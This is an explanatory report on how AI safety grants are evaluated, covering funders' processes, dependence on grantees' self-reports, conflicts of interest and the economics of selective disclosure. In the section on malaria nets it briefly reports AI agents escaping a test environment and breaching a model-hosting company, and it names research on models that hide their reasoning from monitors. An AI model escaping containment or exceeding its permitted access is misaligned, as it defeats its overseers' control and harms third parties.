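# Self-reporting and conflicts of interest in the evaluation of AI safety grants

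## Who evaluates AI safety grants, and what does each party know?

AI safety grants pay for work meant to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They fund technical research on how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, as well as policy work and training for people entering the field. Much of the money comes from private philanthropy. A grantmaker investigates applications and recommends or decides which to fund, and the person or organization that receives the money is the grantee. The evaluator, who judges what a grant achieved, is usually the grantmaker but sometimes an outsider. Evaluation usually happens at renewal, when a grantee asks for another grant.

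Grantmakers get much of their information from self-reports, which are grantees' own accounts in applications, progress reports, survey answers and calls. They also work in a small professional community and may already know the people who apply. How far anyone can trust their judgments depends on both facts, and first of all on who is judging and what they can see.

### Three funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Nearly all its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), it has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014 and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Its AI teams expected to make about $1 billion of grants that year. Roughly another $1 billion goes to global health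 charities, and Coefficient Giving also funds other causes, so one of these round figures is probably a little high. It works like a conventional foundation with specialist staff, in which an investigator builds the case for a grant and senior colleagues approve it.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made smaller grants, averaging a little over $40,000 each. It pooled donations within EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. One fund manager investigated each application, and then the managers voted by score. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), where some LTFF managers also make grants, uses the same design. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, the lead investigator scores the application from -5 to +5, other managers read the assessment and add their own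 scores, and the grant passes if the average clears a threshold of about 2.5 to 3.

In August 2026 the LTFF's managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back and winding the fund down. They will oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The rest will seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has its own full-time team and plans to make grants that are typically below $150,000.

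The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has no standing staff of grantmakers. It organizes grant rounds funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The first round, in late 2019, distributed $2.01 million, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, about $29 million of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Twelve temporary evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, judged that year's applications. SFF estimates a total of $20 million to $40 million for 2026, including new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

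SFF allocates this money through the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each Recommender states how valuable a further dollar to each applicant would be at every level of funding, Tallinn states how far he wants to defer to each Recommender, and software turns these curves into amounts. In simplified form, every Recommender has a budget, and they take turns in the software giving $1,000 to whichever applicant they then value most. Suppose Ana and Ben have $100,000 each, and a research lab and a fellowship program have applied. Ana values the first dollar to the lab at 10 points and the first dollar to the fellowship at 6. Ben values the fellowship at 8 and the lab at zero, but his zero does not prevent Ana from funding the lab. Every score above zero falls by one point for each $20,000 that the applicant has already received from Ana and Ben combined. If Ana were the only Recommender,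 she would give the lab $90,000 and the fellowship $10,000. With Ben also giving, his money lowers her score for the fellowship, so she gives all of hers to the lab, and each applicant ends up with $100,000. If Tallinn trusted Ana more and gave her $150,000 and Ben $50,000, the lab would get $140,000 and the fellowship $60,000.

An applicant therefore needs one enthusiastic Recommender more than it needs agreement among all of them. For example, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $1,014,000 for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, a research organization. The three Recommenders on a specialized "Freedom" track accounted for $1,002,000 of it, and the six on the main track for $12,000. However, Recommenders discuss applications and revise their curves during a round, and in 2025 Tallinn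 could adjust the final amounts himself.

### The life of a grant

Suppose a three-person group wants $400,000 over two years to test whether AI models hide their real reasoning from the people who monitor them. At Coefficient Giving, the grant would usually pass through the five stages described in its *Grantmaking Process*. Investigators find most grantees themselves and hold open calls only occasionally, so an investigator may contact the group first. After a first conversation, the investigator writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they are interested too, a fuller investigation follows, which typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator asks what the group wants to do, what could go wrong, and how it would use grants of different sizes. The decision also depends a lot on the applicants themselves. *What's wrong with grantmaking*,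 an essay of July 2026, includes among a grantmaker's questions how competent the applicants are, what their references look like, and how strongly past colleagues endorse them.

The investigator then sends a longer writeup to a manager and to senior leadership, who discuss it and approve or reject the grant, often within two weeks and typically without further input from the applicant. An outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation then carries out legal checks and gives formal approval, but more than 99.5% of the grants that reached this stage have been funded. The people who decide on a grant therefore mostly judge the investigator's writeup, and much of what the investigator knows came from the applicant.

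After making a grant, Coefficient Giving does not require formal written reports by default. For most grants, the investigator asks about progress and problems about every six months, by phone or with a form. Smaller grants may not have these check-ins. In an older post, Open Philanthropy described such calls as informal and said that what it learned from them was central to deciding whether, and how generously, to renew a grant. When a grant nears its end, Coefficient Giving investigates eligible grantees again, much as it did the first time but with more attention to what has happened since. Its farm animal welfare team publishes its requirements for this stage: a budget, a list of the organization's top accomplishments with evidence of progress, and goals for the next two years.

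At other funders, different people would have decided the same group's application. At the LTFF, the average of the managers' scores determined the decision. At SFF, the group would first need an advance called a Speculation Grant, which a trusted individual approves and which nearly every application in past rounds had. It would then wait for the Recommenders' curves and Tallinn's final adjustments, in a round that takes six to eight months. To get more money later, it would have to file a new application, and SFF warns past grantees that Recommenders change with each round. New Recommenders have no earlier decision of their own to defend, but they also start without whatever the earlier ones learned.

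### From donor to grantee

Money passes from donor to fund to grantmaker to grantee. At each step, one party knows things relevant to the decision that the other does not, which economists call an information asymmetry.

The grantee knows the most. Our three researchers know which failed experiments they left out of their progress reports, how much of each week the lead researcher spent on the project, and whether they would have done the work anyway with another funder's money. The grantmaker learns about the project from conversations, documents and references.

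The grantmaker knows things that the fund's leadership does not, such as how hard they pressed the references, which doubts they left out of the writeup, and how much they like the applicants. Coefficient Giving accepted this gap deliberately. Its *Our Grantmaking So Far*, in a 2017 update, describes a "50/40/10 rule", under which senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of each program officer's grantmaking. For at least 90% of it, two leaders, Holden Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, had to find it easy to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The remaining 10% needed only some basic checks. Up to half of a portfolio could therefore consist of grants that senior staff had not found convincing or had not examined closely. Coefficient Giving allowed this because the program officers were the experts, and approving only grants that their superiors fully understood would have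 wasted that expertise.

The gap between fund and donor is wider still. Donors rarely see the applications a fund turned down, so they can't easily tell whether it chose well. EA Funds cites this gap as a reason to give through a fund, arguing that staff who have seen thousands of applications know the field better than most individuals can. Its new Transformative AI Fund promises quarterly public reports, but projects that need privacy will be left out of the public database and included only in aggregate figures. Such reports are useful, but they share a weakness with a grantee's report to the fund, because the party being judged writes them. The LTFF's managers openly acknowledged how much donors had taken on trust. In *Closing the LTFF*, they said their main reason for retiring the name was that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, which a new team could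 not inherit.

Tallinn's position at SFF is unusual because he is the donor and also makes the final decision on the amounts. This removes a step between the donor and the final decision, but it doesn't change the relationship between the Recommenders and the applicants.

### Hidden information and hidden action

Hidden information is a fact about the grantee or the work that the funder cannot observe, most importantly how good the work is. For example, our researchers may have begun to suspect that their test catches concealment only in small, artificial models, but kept this to themselves. Hidden action is conduct that the funder cannot observe, such as how the grantee spent the time and the money. For example, the lead researcher may have spent half her paid hours on another project.

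Economists say that hidden information leads to adverse selection, in which weak applicants do too well because the funder cannot tell them from strong ones. Hidden action leads to moral hazard, in which a grantee works less hard or strays from the plan because nobody is watching. Receipts, timesheets and milestones help with hidden action, and an accountant who knows nothing about AI can check them. They do very little about hidden information, because a group can account for every dollar and hour and still produce worthless research.

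The terms of a grant affect how much an evaluator can check. SFF labels almost all of its 2025 recommendations as general support, so the organization or project can decide how to use the money. This suits research, where a good team often drops its original plan, but it leaves the evaluator with no detailed plan to compare the spending against. The evaluator has to judge whether the grantee chose good uses for the money, which requires the expertise to assess the research.

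### Why malaria nets are easier

Coefficient Giving also funds malaria bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation publishes a running count, which stood at 473.7 million nets funded and 852.7 million people protected on the page of its announcement *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). It also lists its distributions, with photos and videos. The number of people protected is an estimate (it is exactly 1.8 times the number of nets), but inspectors can check whether nets are hanging over beds, and researchers have measured in randomized trials how much nets reduce child deaths. An evaluator can multiply the number of nets by this measured effect to get a rough figure for lives saved.

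Nobody can do this for AI safety research. The most important outcome is that a catastrophe does not happen, perhaps many years after the renewal decision, and even then it would be hard to say whose work had prevented it. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit, for work on keeping control of AI systems and on models that only pretend to share their trainers' aims. TNW reports that Redwood's chief scientist later helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation is a visible product of Redwood's work, but it cannot show whether Redwood's research has made a worse escape less likely.

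Some results never become public because they concern private policy advice or findings that could help someone do harm. Even when work is published, few readers can tell a deep result from a merely plausible one. Grantmakers are short of time and cover many topics. The LTFF responded by relying on people who spent most of their working lives doing the kind of work it funded. This brought in expertise, but it also meant that the judges came from much the same circle as the applicants.

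Chance makes grantmakers even harder to judge. EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to yield little or nothing, with an occasional "home run" making up for the rest. If each grant has a one-in-twenty chance of being a home run, a good grantmaker who makes twenty grants still has a 36% chance of getting none (0.95^20), while a poor grantmaker may get lucky. Evaluators need a long record to tell the two apart, and they must also be able to recognize a home run.

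### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a private interest or relationship that could bias a person's official judgment, or could reasonably seem to. Suppose a grantmaker's husband works for our three-person group and will keep his salary only if its grant is renewed. She has a conflict as soon as she receives the application, whatever she does next.

The grantmaker is biased if the marriage shifts her judgment. It might make her too generous, or too harsh if she is anxious to look fair, and she may not notice either effect. She commits misconduct if she breaks a duty, for instance by hiding the marriage from colleagues who have to approve the grant. A grantmaker can have a conflict of interest and still judge well, so saying that she has one is not an accusation.

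Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers both actual and perceived conflicts, and requires investigators to disclose close relationships that could create either. It also acknowledges that many staff have close personal ties to organizations and communities that benefit from the funder's grants, and that these ties can provide useful context. The grantmaker in the example, for instance, may well know better than any of her colleagues how her husband's group actually spends its time.

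## How much do evaluators depend on what grantees report?

Few grantmakers get such an inside view of a project. What they learn after paying out a grant depends mostly on what they ask the grantee, how closely they read the answer, and whether they have time to look at other evidence. All of the main AI safety funders have little time for that.

### Follow-up at the Long-Term Future Fund

In 2019 a reader asked the LTFF's managers whether they planned to follow up on their grants. Oliver Habryka, one of them, replied that he would like to, but that solid follow-up took more continuous attention than any of them could give. He had considered hiring someone half-time to help. For the time being, he expected to examine a past grant in detail when its recipient applied for another. He thought this would cover a good share of the grants, since many grantees would reapply, and that he would evaluate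 them better with a real decision at stake.

He was probably right about the stakes. Someone deciding whether to spend another $50,000 reads a progress report more carefully than someone filling in a database. But the grantees who reapply are not a random sample. Suppose ten people each get six months' salary to move into AI safety research. Three find jobs at research organizations and never need the LTFF again, three give up and go back to software engineering, and four apply for another six months. The fund looks closely at the four middling cases and skips both its best results and its worst. It may hear about the three successes anyway, because they stay in the field. The three who left have no reason to write, and nobody asks them. A grantee who knows a project went badly can also avoid the review by not reapplying, or by going to a different funder.

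The fund's growth then made follow-up harder. Asya Bergal, who became chair in 2021, published the figures when she stepped down. In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications, about four times as many, and made 263 grants, almost eight times as many. The managers still worked part-time, generally three to ten hours a week. If eight of them had averaged six hours a week for fifty weeks, they would have had 2,400 hours in total, or less than three hours per application, even with no time spent following up on past grants. For most applications, only one manager investigated and Bergal acted as a second reader.

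The managers once told readers that they would probably retrospectively evaluate only a small percentage of grants. One of them hoped to compare the managers' voting scores with later results to find out whether the fund did better with grants that everyone liked or grants that one manager loved.

By 2024 the evidence the managers used varied a lot from grant to grant. In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a grant of $40,680 to a master's student at Stanford. They took the outcome from his progress report: he had more time for research, produced several publications and got into four of the six PhD programs he applied to. An outsider could confirm the publications and the offers. But only he could estimate from experience how much he would have achieved with a part-time job instead of the grant, and his estimate would still be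 a guess.

For a $1,500 grant for computing time, the managers could point to a published paper and benchmark that anyone can read. They also funded a group that maintains websites for the AI safety community, partly because Habryka had heard of many people it had helped. Before giving $17,000 to an anonymous biosecurity researcher, Linchuan Zhang asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked the academic's reasoning with another outside researcher. Zhang still had to defer to these advisers more than was comfortable.

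Evaluators still depend on other people's judgment even when grantees publish their work. Some LTFF grantees had worked on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Zhang thought this research, together with similar work at Anthropic, was among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had provided enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted to lacking the technical expertise to settle it.

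Donors saw less than the managers did, and grantees had some influence over what donors saw. The managers wrote in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a report on that round of grants, that they checked all public reports with the grantees before publishing them. Bergal later stopped requiring detailed reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. In the eleven months that Zhang and colleagues cover, 25 grantees asked the fund to anonymize its public reports on their grants, and another 13 asked it to publish no report at all. These 38 grantees had received about $1.3 million. Some had good reasons, such as work on dangerous biology, but an outside evaluator can do little to assess a grant without knowing who received it.

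The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has the full-time staff that Habryka lacked in 2019. In *Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds tells donors that this team tracks the outcomes of the applications it sees. It lists nothing that grantees must report, so it is unclear how the team will track outcomes or how much it will rely on asking grantees. EA Funds expects to publish the fund's first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and says these reports will include an assessment of impact.

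Lightcone Commons, which also uses the S-process, expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the managers have copied almost all LTFF applications to the new platform where applicants agreed. Several funders may therefore now rely on an account that a grantee wrote for a single funder. This saves applicants a lot of work, but agreement among funders who read the same application is not independent confirmation of its claims.

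### New readers every year at SFF

SFF's Recommenders change with each round. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) is an account by one of that year's Recommenders. SFF received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, and asked each Recommender to spend one hour looking over the tops of the applications and scoring their interest in each from 0 to 4. That allows about 18 seconds per application, which the Recommender said was not feasible. The applications were so long that the Recommender read none in full. Recommenders often worked from AI-generated summaries instead.

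The critique also says most Recommenders had never done the job before, and that by default they could not see what professional grantmakers knew about the applicants. Nobody was responsible for following an applicant from year to year. Another Recommender from the same round endorsed the whole critique. The critic still considered SFF's decisions moderately good, and guessed that they achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

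SFC, which runs SFF, replied with corrections. It said Recommenders had to skim all of the proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they divided up the closer investigation with a tool for claiming proposals. SFC also defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more low-effort submissions, which would take attention away from serious ones. It did not dispute that Recommenders used AI summaries or that nobody followed applicants between rounds.

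The corrections matter because 50 applications are far more manageable than 200. Even so, SFF had told Recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work, which would allow an average of at most 36 minutes for each of their 50 applications. The work took much longer than 30 hours, at least for the Recommender who wrote the critique. Dividing up the proposals also lets one Recommender investigate an applicant properly while the others read the notes.

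However, it does not ensure that Recommenders know what a group promised in an earlier application. Imagine that SFF funded the three-person group from the previous section in 2025, and that the group promised to release its test for hidden reasoning by the next spring. The test fails, and the group's 2026 application describes promising early results from a different project. A grantmaker who had handled the first grant would probably ask what happened to the test. A new Recommender would have to find the old application and compare the two. A summary makes this comparison less likely, because it shortens the group's account without checking it and may omit the one sentence that would have led the Recommender to ask about the test.

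### Private information at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving has the continuity that SFF lacks. In May 2026 one of its AI team leaders, who was recruiting new grantmakers, said the staff had made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and had watched what those grants did or didn't achieve. The leader also cited Coefficient Giving's special access, as a funder, to private information about grantees and their impact.

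The claim is plausible. A grantee will often tell its main funder about unpublished results, a departing co-founder or a government office that has asked for advice. A funder with many grantees also hears from some of them about the others. The same team leader looked at a recent list of SFF grantees and wrote that specific information made the case for funding some of them look weaker. The team leader suggested that grantmakers with more time and context might have decided differently.

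Some of Coefficient Giving's private information about grantees presumably comes from regular check-in calls with them, so it isn't independent. After each call, staff at what was then Open Philanthropy wrote up "updates, lessons, and impact" for their colleagues. Open Philanthropy had originally expected to do or publish more follow-up on individual grants than this. Outsiders can't examine the notes, so if they disagree with the funder about a grantee, they can't tell whether it knows something important or has just heard a more persuasive account.

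Coefficient Giving also struggles to keep its information up to date. When a reader asked why some well-regarded organizations still needed money, the team leader gave several reasons. Some wanted a wider range of funders, and others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Some had only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient Giving could not investigate such claims from every grantee every few months. Others were waiting for a renewal or expansion that no staff would be free to consider soon.

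The team leader expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If one grantmaker looks after 40 active grants, two calls a year with each grantee means 80 calls to prepare, hold and write up, on top of investigating new grants and finding people to start new organizations. Coefficient Giving can therefore probably examine a few grantees very closely, but for the rest it has to rely on calls and whatever news reaches it between them.

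### What alumni tell MATS

Self-reports from training programs go through an extra step, because participants tell the program how it affected them and the program passes the results on to funders and the public. One example is MATS, which pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. The LTFF funded it early on, and Bergal later counted it among the fund's great grants.

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. It asked about their current work, job applications, publications and contacts, and how MATS had contributed to them. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 72 alumni (46%) responded. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, meaning research on giving AI systems the right aims or on containing systems that lack them.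 Another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently.

The missing answers could change this figure a lot. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, so about 85 did not answer. The 78% represents 56 people, so the true share would be 36% if no non-respondents were doing alignment work and 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't show where the true share falls between them. People who left the field have less reason to answer a survey from their old training program, so the true share is probably below 78%.

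A correction to the same analysis shows how much a few responses can change a result. Only one of the 72 respondents, or 1.4%, reported working on AI capabilities, that is, on making AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni gave this answer in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. MATS mentioned them for transparency and calculated that including them would raise the share to 4.1%. It rightly added that this figure would also be misleading, because other alumni had answered late too. But a funder that worries about training people who go on to speed up AI development would want to know about these two alumni.

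MATS reported that 78% of those who answered said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, but this figure combines two very different answers. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the paper would never have appeared can honestly choose "possibly". Respondents also classified their own jobs, and people on safety teams at large AI companies generally chose alignment or control. People in the field disagree about whether particular jobs at these companies reduce risk, and the survey results rely on the judgment of the people who hold them. MATS also asked about harm, and some alumni replied that the program had taken time away from learning to code or strained relations with a PhD supervisor.

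MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, but it published no response rate. In the podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution puts the number of alumni at about 446, so if MATS wrote to roughly that many people, a little over a quarter replied. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are heavily overrepresented, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Its summary also reports that 50% to 80% or more of respondents were at AI safety organizations, depending on the cohort, but its table shows at least 83% in every cohort. Some of these cohorts had only four or six respondents.

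MATS's leaders know that surveys of this kind have limits, and after the 2024 survey the program began to look up where each of its alumni worked instead of relying on their answers. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, wrote that an independent analysis by a capable team would obviously be better than one by the program or its funders. But he doubted that such a team would be easy to staff, because it would need people with serious expertise in AI safety strategy, whom grantmakers were already struggling to hire.

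### Three years of ACX Grants

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, runs a small grants program that gives an unusually open view of what grantees report. Its first two rounds cost about $3 million and funded projects ranging from deworming drugs to AI safety. Alexander asked the grantees for updates and published summaries or their own words, including reports of failed projects.

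A year after the first round, Alexander asked grantees to rate their progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. *ACX Grants Project Updates* (2022) reports an average of 6.5, which includes some projects it does not describe in full. Of the 33 published ratings, 24 were above 5 and only five were below. Alexander saw three possible explanations: the grantees had been too pessimistic when they applied, they were now exaggerating, or their projects had gone better than expected. An evaluator can't tell which is right from the ratings alone. It also isn't always clear what a rating measures. One forecasting project was rated 6 although the grantee had, with Alexander's approval, made it a low priority after winning much larger grants for other work. Another grantee gave himself a 1 because he had not started, and later returned the money.

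Alexander wrote to the first group again after three years and to the second after one. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) reports no update for 13 of the 40 projects in the first group and 4 of the 33 in the second. Many of his requests had gone to spam folders, so a missing reply was weak evidence of failure. One grantee who did not reply had influenced proposals in Congress on science funding, and another was running an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. But the projects without updates also included an open-source vaccine project with no public news since 2022 and two projects about which Alexander could find nothing.

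Of the 13 grantees in the first group who stopped replying, 11 had published ratings in 2022, with an average of 6.1, compared with 7.0 for the other 22 grantees with published ratings. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is consistent with the worry that funders hear less from projects that are going badly.

Alexander filled some of the gaps from websites, LinkedIn profiles, news coverage and, in one case, an AI model's summary of a laboratory's recent publications. Even a detailed reply often left him unsure what a project had achieved. A startup trying to produce human eggs and sperm from other cells sent him a technical account of its progress. The only evaluator he trusted to understand it had recently started a competing company, so he could only hope that the news was good. Many of his science grantees had published papers, but he found it hard to judge whether the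 papers had led to any useful change.

In his next round, Alexander received 654 applications and funded 42. Volunteer experts helped him assess a shortlist. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he turned down some good ideas because his team could not evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting them. Weak checking can therefore hurt honest applicants too, because a funder may turn down a promising application if it can't verify the applicant's account.

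## Why do grantees' reports lean favorable?

Grantees who hope for another grant have strong reasons to look successful and few reasons to look like failures, so most errors in their reports are favorable. This is a problem for funders who can't verify the reports, because the errors don't cancel out across a large portfolio, as they roughly would if grantees erred in both directions. Grantees don't have to lie for this to happen, because a report can leave the reader thinking too well of the project even if every sentence in it is true.

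### How honest reports mislead

Imagine that our three-person group has nearly finished its two-year grant and is writing a progress report on its test for hidden reasoning. The test worked on small models but caught almost nothing on a large commercial one. The group reports the results on small models and leaves out the large one. The researchers may not think of this as hiding anything, since the grantmaker asked what they had accomplished and a failed experiment doesn't feel like an accomplishment. But the grantmaker, unaware of the failure, may fund another group that plans to repeat the failed experiment.

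The group might also try, say, five versions of the test and report only the one with the highest score. Suppose the idea behind the test is worthless, but each version has a 20% chance of looking good by luck. If the versions are independent, at least one of the five will look good 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). Versions of the same test tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure would probably be somewhat lower. The grantmaker sees one good result and doesn't know about the other four. The success itself may be an accident here, whereas leaving out the large model made a real success look broader than it was.

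Or the group might redefine its goal afterward. In its application, the group promised a test that AI companies could run on models in everyday use. After two years it has a collection of examples in which small models conceal their reasoning, and it presents this collection in its report as the aim of the project. Changing the goal may have been wise, and a general-support grant allows it. The problem is that the report doesn't mention the original goal. Almost any project produces something, so a grantee that chooses its goal at the end will always seem to have met it.

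Sincere overestimation is harder to deal with, because the grantee isn't holding anything back. The three researchers have spent two years on their test and may honestly believe that it will soon work on large models. Funders probably support a disproportionate number of such optimists. As Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the winner of a sealed-bid auction tends to have overestimated the prize, because bidders who valued it less bid less. Grants may select for overestimation in a similar way, since people who consider their own idea mediocre mostly don't apply, and the most confident applicants often make the most persuasive case.

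The prospect of an audit might deter a group from inventing results for the large model, because the group would know it was lying and could be caught. It does little to change a report whose authors believe what they wrote.

### How much a favorable report tells a funder

A favorable report is good evidence only if weak projects seldom produce one. Let p be the share of projects that are good, and let m be the chance that a weak project reports favorably. If good projects always report favorably, then

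P(good | favorable report) = p / (p + (1 − p)m)

Suppose a funder has 100 projects, of which 30 are good (p = 0.3), and all 30 report favorably. If 40% of the weak projects also report favorably (m = 0.4), they add 28 favorable reports, and 52% of the favorable reports come from good projects. If 80% of the weak projects report favorably (m = 0.8), they add 56, and the share from good projects drops to 35%. The funder already knew that 30% of its projects were good, so it learns very little from the reports.

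Reporting only the best of five results makes a weak project more likely to look good. If each weak project runs its test once and has a 20% chance of looking good, a project with a favorable report has a 68% chance of being good. If each weak project runs its test five times and reports the best result, that 68% chance falls to 39%, although the reports look the same.

A funder that knew m could discount every report accordingly, but in practice it has to guess, and m varies between grantees. Applying the same discount to everyone gives too little credit to successful grantees that would have admitted failure, and too much to those that would have reported success whatever happened.

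### Why silence doesn't expose failures

In theory, a funder could avoid favorable reporting by treating anything a grantee leaves out as bad news. Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, each worked out a form of this argument in 1981. In Milgrom's version, a salesman knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misstate them. If it costs nothing to communicate and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should adopt what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assume the missing facts are very unfavorable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

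Economists call this unraveling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, explains it with students whose GPAs are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with at least a 3.8 disclose their GPAs. The others average 2.9, and an employer who knows this will treat every silent student as a 2.9. Anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now does better by disclosing. The students who are still silent then average only 2.45, so those above 2.45 disclose too. This continues until only the student with the lowest GPA has nothing to gain from disclosure.

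If grant reports worked this way, our group would have to reveal its poor result on the large model, because the grantmaker would assume an even worse one if the group left it out. But the grantmaker doesn't know whether the group ever tested a large model. The group might not have had access to one, or might have run out of time.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why company managers withhold information that would affect the share price but not future earnings. In the model Smith takes from it, some managers have no news and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

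To apply the model to grants, suppose many groups have built tests like ours, and that their scores on a large AI model would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. A quarter of the groups never ran their test and can't prove that they didn't. Every group with a score below 33 then does best to say nothing. Half of the silent groups have no score and would average 50 if they ran the test, while the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. A careful funder will therefore treat every silent group as if it had scored 33, so a group that scored 40 gains by reporting its score and a group that scored 20 gains by hiding it. Even if only one group in 25 had no score, groups with scores below about 17 would still gain by hiding them.

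The funder's estimates in this example are right on average, but it overrates groups that hide bad scores. Because those groups stay silent, it underrates honest groups that have no scores to report.

Unraveling also stops early when groups lose something by disclosing, as Smith shows with models from the early 1980s. If every group had a score but lost the equivalent of 10 points by reporting it, groups below 20 would keep quiet. Writing up a failed experiment properly can take weeks, and a few results in AI safety could help someone do harm. A funder can't easily tell these reasons for silence from embarrassment.

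A funder can restore some of the pressure to disclose bad results by asking a specific question. "Did you try the test on a large model?" is much harder to dodge than "How is the project going?", because a grantee with a bad result must admit it, refuse to answer or lie. But the funder has to know enough about the research to think of the question.

Grantmakers also have to be skeptical about what grantees leave out, and people often aren't skeptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about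 silence unless they got repeated feedback.

A grantmaker who knows the field and can ask questions is in a better position than a player in a simple game. But grantmakers get very little of the feedback that might have made the players more skeptical. A grantmaker may never find out about the experiment our group left out, and so never learn to ask about the next omission.

### Choosing work that will look good

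Bias can affect the work itself as well as the report. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the narrow skills tested. Some teachers might also cheat, like one in South Carolina who gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

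In the economists' model, a worker has several tasks and finds effort on each equally tiring, so a larger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure performance on those other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. Sometimes it is best to pay a fixed wage and ignore measured performance, even when the measure is good.

For most grantees, renewal is the biggest reward. Suppose a group has ten weeks before it must apply, and could either write another paper from data it already has or check its main result on models from three other companies. The paper would add to its list of accomplishments. The check would at best confirm what the grantmaker already believes, and at worst refute the group's best result just before the decision. So the group writes the paper and reports it accurately. A more honest report wouldn't solve the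 problem, because the group made the wrong choice before it wrote the report.

Grantees can only choose their work in this way if they know what funders reward. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who was one of the Recommenders in SFF's 2021 round, published an unusually blunt account of it. The round distributed $9.6 million. He listed ten things that would get an organization more money, and stressed that they were not the ten things he would like organizations to do:

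1. Apply in the first place.
2. Request a large sum.
3. Make a believable case for being able to use it well.
4. Tell a clear story about impact that fits a familiar type of work.
5. Show basic competence in ways that strangers can recognize.
6. Show basic commitment to the cause.
7. Get to know insiders without creating an obvious conflict of interest.
8. Steer clear of conspicuous risks of doing harm.
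9. Avoid associations that make people uneasy.
10. Don't let anyone catch you in a lie.

The fourth item most clearly rewards presentation. Mowshowitz saw Recommenders accept standard descriptions of impact, such as writing policy papers or gaining influence, without much evidence that the work would achieve anything. The ninth also depends more on appearances than on the quality of the work. Funders should care about competence, but Recommenders were short of time and relied heavily on general impressions. An organization with several small, visible successes could look more competent than one that had tried something ambitious and failed.

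Large requests did well partly because of how the software worked. Its default setting was that the value of each extra dollar to an applicant fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the last dollar the applicant could use. If a Recommender accepted that an applicant could use $1 million, the value fell to half at $500,000, but if the applicant could use only $100,000, it fell to half at $50,000. If two organizations were equally good, the one that claimed it could spend more was therefore likely to get more.

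The last item on the list shows how hard it can be to penalize a misleading claim fairly. One organization got less money because Recommenders thought it had based its impact claims on an invalid calculation, and it hadn't corrected them when someone pointed this out. Mowshowitz mostly forgave the error because his own calculation still showed plenty of impact, and he thought the grantmaking system put organizations under a lot of pressure to make such claims. He also noted that the problem wouldn't have come up if the organization had left out the calculation. Unfortunately, applicants can learn from this that a vague claim is less risky than a precise one, because it gives evaluators nothing to check.

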